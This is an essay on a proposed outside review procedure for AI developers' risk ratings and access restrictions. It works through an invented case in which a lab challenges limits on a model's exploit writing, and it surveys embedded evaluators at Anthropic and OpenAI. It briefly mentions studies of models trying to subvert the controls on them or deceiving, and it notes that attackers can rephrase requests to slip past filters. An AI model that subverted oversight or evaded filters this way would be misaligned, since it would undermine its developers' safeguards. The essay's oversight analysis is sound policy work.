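A few companies have accepted binding decisions from outsiders. A founding member of Meta's Oversight Board explains in Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* that the board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but its broader recommendations don't. In one such ruling, the board overturned Meta's removal of an anti-scam video from Taiwanese authorities. The founding member wants technology companies to accept binding decisions from bodies that they don't appoint and that more than one company funds.

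Meta's Oversight Board is a useful precedent for individual refusals, but a weaker one for decisions about whole models. Meta can usually take a post down again if the board wrongly restores it, but nobody could recall a model's weights if a reviewer wrongly ordered the developer to publish them. A reviewer could more safely order hosted access for one vetted applicant, since the developer could monitor her use and end it if she broke the terms.

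If a developer has classified a model too leniently, reversing the decision would mean imposing a restriction. Just Security proposed in April that regulators should be able to test a model before its general release and pause the release if its capabilities exceed a threshold set in advance. The company could keep training and refining the model during the pause. A pause would be easier to undo than a release of weights, but delay also harms people, so the pause would need an expiry date or a requirement that the regulator justify each extension.

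## What would a workable review procedure look like?

A review procedure for AI models has to be fast, because a restriction may last only weeks, as the one on Mythos Preview did. One possible procedure has ten steps and takes about eight weeks. Most of its parts come from other fields or published proposals, but the sequence, the deadlines and the parts marked "new" do not.

| Step | Possible rule | Origin |
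|---|---|---|
| Published reasons | The developer explains each rating and general restriction at release | State AI laws and EU platform rules; explaining why a narrower limit wouldn't do is new |
| Reconsideration | The developer answers a challenger within 14 days | EU platform rules |
| Screening | The review body accepts or rejects the case within 5 days | New |
| Choice of reviewers | Three people drawn by lot from a standing list | Commercial arbitration, adapted |
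| Secure access | Reviewers see confidential evidence and run tests on site | Existing outside reviews of AI companies |
| Interim rules | A restriction stays in force; a disputed release may be narrowed | New, with a time limit from the FRONTIER Act |
| Standard of review | More deference on ratings than on the breadth of restrictions | EU court review; the split is new |
| Decision | A majority rules in writing within 30 days of the panel's appointment | The US secrecy appeals panel |
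| Remedy | Often partial, and always with a date for reconsideration | The secrecy panel's partial releases; Sexton's call for reversible, time-bound decisions |
| Publication | The public gets a summary and a regulator gets the full ruling | Khan's proposal for developers' reports |

### Reasons, reconsideration and screening

A developer could publish its whole risk analysis with redactions, or a short statement of what it found, which version it tested and why a narrower limit wouldn't be enough. The short statement is quicker to write and less likely to reveal something dangerous, but critics can test the argument in a full analysis. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, and METR thought the survey's size and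 framing made it weak evidence. METR could make this criticism because Anthropic had written its argument down. A short public statement might be enough if the developer also files an unredacted analysis with a regulator, which could check that nothing important is missing.

The challenger would then ask the developer to reconsider. The staff who made the decision know the evidence best, but colleagues who took no part in it have less reason to defend it. A developer can revise its reasoning quickly under outside review. METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February version of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and had received a revised version by 3 March. If the developer doesn't answer within 14 days, the challenger should be able to treat this as a refusal.

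Hearing every complaint would overwhelm a small panel, so the review body could require some evidence with each one. This seems fairer than a fee, which would deter a university more than a rival company. A user who was refused access would prove her identity and describe the work that the restriction blocks. Someone who alleges that a model was classified too leniently may have lost no work, so she would instead submit a test result or document that the developer hadn't addressed. The body could combine similar complaints into one case.

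### Reviewers and access

Anthropic and OpenAI currently choose their own outside evaluators, which worries experts cited in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. In commercial arbitration, each side often picks one arbitrator and those two choose a third. This gives both sides some confidence in the panel, but also encourages them to pick allies. Drawing all three names by lot from a standing list avoids that problem, and each side could still reject one name. Anthropic's policy describes a suitable reviewer as "expert, experienced, credible, candid and disinterested", which is a sensible test for the list. It would be hard to meet, because few people who understand these models well are independent of the companies that make them.

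Remote review would be cheaper and let more people serve as reviewers, but on-site review is safer when the evidence includes unpatched flaws. For a 2025 pilot review, Anthropic gave METR unredacted internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. A panel would need similar access and would also need to run its own tests.

### What happens to the model in the meantime

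During a review, a disputed restriction could stay in force, and the developer could narrow a disputed release. A challenger who is wrongly restricted during the review usually loses a few weeks of work, but nobody can take back attack code that customers obtain in that time.

This reasoning depends on the likely harms, so the rule needs exceptions. A hospital that needs a restricted model to analyse an attack on its own network can't wait eight weeks. The panel should be able to order supervised access for the hospital within a day or two.

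Narrowing a release can also harm customers who depend on the service. If every complaint narrowed a release, a rival could disrupt a product launch by filing one. The panel should therefore act only on serious evidence and limit only the disputed function, for example by requiring identity checks for requests to write exploits. Its order could lapse after 45 days unless renewed, matching the longest provisional order under the FRONTIER Act.

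### How the panel decides

The panel could check whether the developer followed its own procedure, ask whether the evidence supports the developer's conclusion, or decide the question afresh. The procedural check is quick but, like Anthropic's yearly compliance review, would miss many wrong ratings. A fresh decision would catch more mistakes, but it could take months and wouldn't necessarily be more accurate. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports researchers' warnings that tests often fail to predict how AI systems behave in the real world, and the panel's tests would have the same weakness.

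For ratings, the best compromise is probably to ask whether the evidence supports the developer's conclusion. A reviewer can then find a conclusion unsupported without proving it false. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* similarly assesses whether Anthropic provided adequate information for its major claims. The panel should defer less to the developer on how broad a restriction is, because the developer has no special knowledge of what excluded users lose and may benefit commercially from excluding them.

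Developers would accept an advisory ruling more readily, but they could ignore it more easily. One compromise is for the panel to make binding rulings on whether a single applicant gets access and whether the developer must reconsider its rating, while leaving the rating itself to the developer. A developer that kept a rating against the panel's advice would have to explain why in public. The panel would publish a summary without dangerous details and state whether leaving them out made its reasoning harder to judge.

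### Remedies short of ordering a release

| Remedy | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Better reasons | The decision may be right, but the stated evidence doesn't support it | The challenger still lacks access |
| Retesting | The tests were too small, outdated or run on the wrong version | It takes time, and the developer may repeat its mistake |
| Supervised research access | One applicant's work is safe enough, but general access isn't | It helps nobody else |
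| Narrower filters | Developers can separate the harmless work from the harmful | Attackers may disguise their requests |
| Expiry unless renewed | The danger is likely to fall as defenders fix flaws or rivals catch up | The developer may renew it routinely |

Panels could combine supervised access with an expiry date for the restriction. Supervised access is often the quickest way to help a challenger. An expiry date also helps people who never complain, because the developer has to justify renewing the restriction. For an especially dangerous capability, the restriction should continue until the developer has finished reviewing it, so that a missed deadline doesn't open the model to everyone.

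### An invented case

Halden AI, its model Corvid and the other parties in this case are invented. On 1 March 2027, Halden releases Corvid and rates it above the company's cyber threshold, which covers models that can break into well-defended networks. In Halden's tests, Corvid wrote working exploits for 24 of 40 software flaws, compared with 3 for its predecessor. Halden blocks exploit writing for everyone except commercial security firms in its trusted access programme.

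A university laboratory studies whether patches for hospital equipment work. To test a patch, its researchers need an exploit for the flaw the patch is supposed to fix. On 8 March, the laboratory asks Halden to reconsider, reporting that a freely downloadable model, running in the laboratory's own software, wrote working exploits for 14 of 20 old flaws. Halden refuses on 22 March because many hospitals haven't installed the patches, so exploits for old flaws are still dangerous.

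The laboratory files its case on 25 March, and the review body accepts it five days later. A rival developer submits test results supporting the case, but the body doesn't let it see Halden's files. On 2 April, the body draws three reviewers: a security engineer, a statistician and a former judge. Halden's restriction stays in force.

Halden gives the panel its test logs, its incident records and a version of Corvid without filters. The laboratory hands over its software and a description of its planned experiments. Over three weeks, the panel's testers give Corvid and the downloadable model the same tools and one attempt at each flaw.

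| Flaws tested | Corvid | Downloadable model |
|---|---|---|
| Patched more than a year ago | 31 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
| Disclosed in the past month | 22 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

For recent flaws, Corvid's lead is 45 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 25 to 61 points, assuming the two models' results are independent. The panel concludes that Corvid adds substantial marginal risk for these flaws. For old flaws, the lead is 10 points, and the interval runs from a 9-point lead for the downloadable model to a 29-point lead for Corvid. Halden therefore hasn't shown much difference between the models on old flaws, although these results don't establish that the two are equally dangerous.

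The panel also tries a narrower filter meant to let everyone work on old flaws. The filter allows 460 of 500 requests about old flaws, but it also allows 35 of 500 about recent ones. An attacker could keep rephrasing a request until it got through.

On 30 April the panel upholds Halden's rating and its general restriction, but rules by two votes to one that Halden must give the laboratory access. The majority reasons that even if Corvid adds some risk on old flaws, a known laboratory with monitored accounts is unlikely to misuse it, and hospitals would benefit substantially. The dissenting reviewer points to the possible 29-point lead and thinks Halden should have the benefit of the doubt until someone runs a larger test.

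Halden must give six named researchers access to Corvid for a year, on its own servers and only for flaws patched more than a year ago. It can end access if they break the terms. Halden must also improve and retest the narrower filter by 1 September. Its restriction on old flaws will expire on that date unless it publishes new reasons to keep the restriction. The panel publishes a summary on 14 May and leaves out the names of flaws that hospitals haven't yet fixed.

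### The same case as a complaint of under-classification

Suppose instead that Halden had rated Corvid below its cyber threshold and let every customer use it to write exploits. Halden argues that 24 successes against isolated programs don't show that Corvid can break into a well-defended network. The laboratory can now test Corvid without special permission, and reports that the model broke into a defended test network in 2 of 10 attempts.

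The laboratory no longer has to show that Halden blocked its work, since its new evidence is enough to pass the screening. The laboratory sends the attack details confidentially so that others can't use the complaint to carry out the attack. Halden's customers can also submit evidence, because they might lose access as a result of a ruling.

After checking the laboratory's logs, the panel orders Halden on 5 April to limit exploit writing to customers who have verified their identity. Other functions stay open to everyone. The order lasts 45 days.

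The comparison with the downloadable model now matters only for deciding how far to limit the release. The panel repeats the network attack with a different set of defences, and Corvid succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts. Since Halden's threshold covers any model that can break in, three successes are strong evidence that Corvid meets it, provided the test network counts as well defended.

The panel finds that the evidence doesn't support Halden's rating. It doesn't choose a new one, but Halden has 14 days to reconsider and to show that its safeguards would be adequate for the higher rating. If Halden keeps the low rating without a good answer, the panel sends the file to a regulator that can limit the model.

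### The embedded evaluators

The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI already have some of the access such a panel would need. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators access to Anthropic comparable to an employee's, and Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI.

Anthropic has come closer to keeping its promise. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun work. Reuters reports that the team's six members have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The team can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. To limit leaks, it keeps its work from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic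 can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers.

Other evaluators at Anthropic have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report. It has the lowest of three tiers of access, so it needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic said it would consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the review.

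OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on 16 November. Most of their work concerns whether models misbehave and whether OpenAI would notice:

- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards.
- Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
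- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December assessing OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

This falls short of Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff, decides its requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though the board's Safety and Security Committee will receive its full findings. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has too much control over what the assessors investigate. In OpenAI's defence, it had no legal duty to admit the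 assessors, and Transluce will disclose which requests for access OpenAI refused.

No announced mandate lets an evaluator hear a challenge from a refused user or an outside critic. Transluce can take disagreements about access, redactions and other working conditions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, but its terms don't mention disputed ratings. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that none of the four OpenAI assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety commitments. Even the committee may be a weak last resort. In a 2026 campaign report, Not For Private Gain saw early signs that OpenAI's nonprofit, which the committee is part of, was not overseeing the company closely enough.

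METR's team at Anthropic is better placed to affect a rating because it can publish a finding that the evidence doesn't support the rating. But under the announced terms, Anthropic doesn't have to change the rating. Companies could partly fix this by letting evaluators accept evidence from outsiders and requiring a written answer to each finding.

### Who could run it?

A regulator could compel developers to hand over evidence and obey its rulings, and it could consult classified intelligence. Khan suggests that because there are only about five leading developers, government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones. But CAISI, the obvious American candidate, has a budget of $15 million, and Sexton wants Congress to give it at least $100 million a year.

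Licensed private verifiers, as in the FRONTIER Act, could pay technical experts more than an agency could and would face less political pressure, but they would depend on fees from the companies they review. At the least, a verifier that has approved a model shouldn't hear a complaint about it, because it would be judging its own work.

Courts are the most independent option, but they are usually too slow, and judges would need technical experts to explain the evidence. They can still examine a developer's conduct after something goes wrong. California sued OpenAI in November over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control" in 80 incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In individual disputes over access or ratings, courts are better suited to hearing appeals about whether a review panel acted fairly and within its powers.

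An industry panel could start soonest because it needs no new law. Developers could agree by contract to cooperate and accept its rulings. But they would be tempted to appoint sympathetic reviewers, and a panel of competitors might agree too readily that outsiders shouldn't have access. Anthropic's own policy treats voluntary review by independent bodies as a short-term measure. It says third parties should eventually decide which developers have to make a safety case and whether their arguments are adequate.

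The best arrangement is probably an independent panel of expert reviewers who serve fixed terms, with a legal duty to hear cases and a right of appeal to a court. A regulator would enforce the panel's orders but wouldn't choose the reviewers for a particular case. Until a legislature creates this panel, a voluntary one could handle refusals of access and test whether the deadlines are realistic.

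### How it could fail

Reviewers may come to favour the companies they depend on. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays its evaluator Accenture directly and also runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess. According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR refuses payment for its evaluations. This helps, but METR still relies on the companies for access and tokens. A levy on all large developers could pay for the panel, so that no reviewer's income depended on one company's approval.

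Rivals may bring tactical complaints or pay someone else to bring them. Challengers should have to disclose who funds their case, and the panel could make them pay the costs of a complaint they knew to be false. The panel shouldn't punish an honest complaint that fails, or researchers would stop bringing uncertain but important evidence.

Leaks could reveal trade secrets or help attackers, so only the reviewers and their testers should see the most dangerous material. But strict secrecy can discourage staff from cooperating. According to thezvi, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in 2026, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately while working with outside safety experts. Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that they had followed the working norms of the time and that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Whoever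 is right, employees need written rules on what they may tell a panel, and protection from retaliation if they follow them.

The panel may also rule after the developer has replaced the model. If the ruling covered only that model, Halden could escape it by releasing Corvid 2. The ruling could instead cover a function, such as writing exploits for old flaws, and apply to later models until the developer shows that the evidence has changed.

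Shorter deadlines would help too, but they make mistakes more likely. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had so much material to cover in their six days at OpenAI that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' work was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident", according to Mother Jones. A panel with 30 days should therefore take on narrow questions. It might find out in that time whether Corvid adds much risk from old flaws, but it could not work out every way Corvid could be misused.
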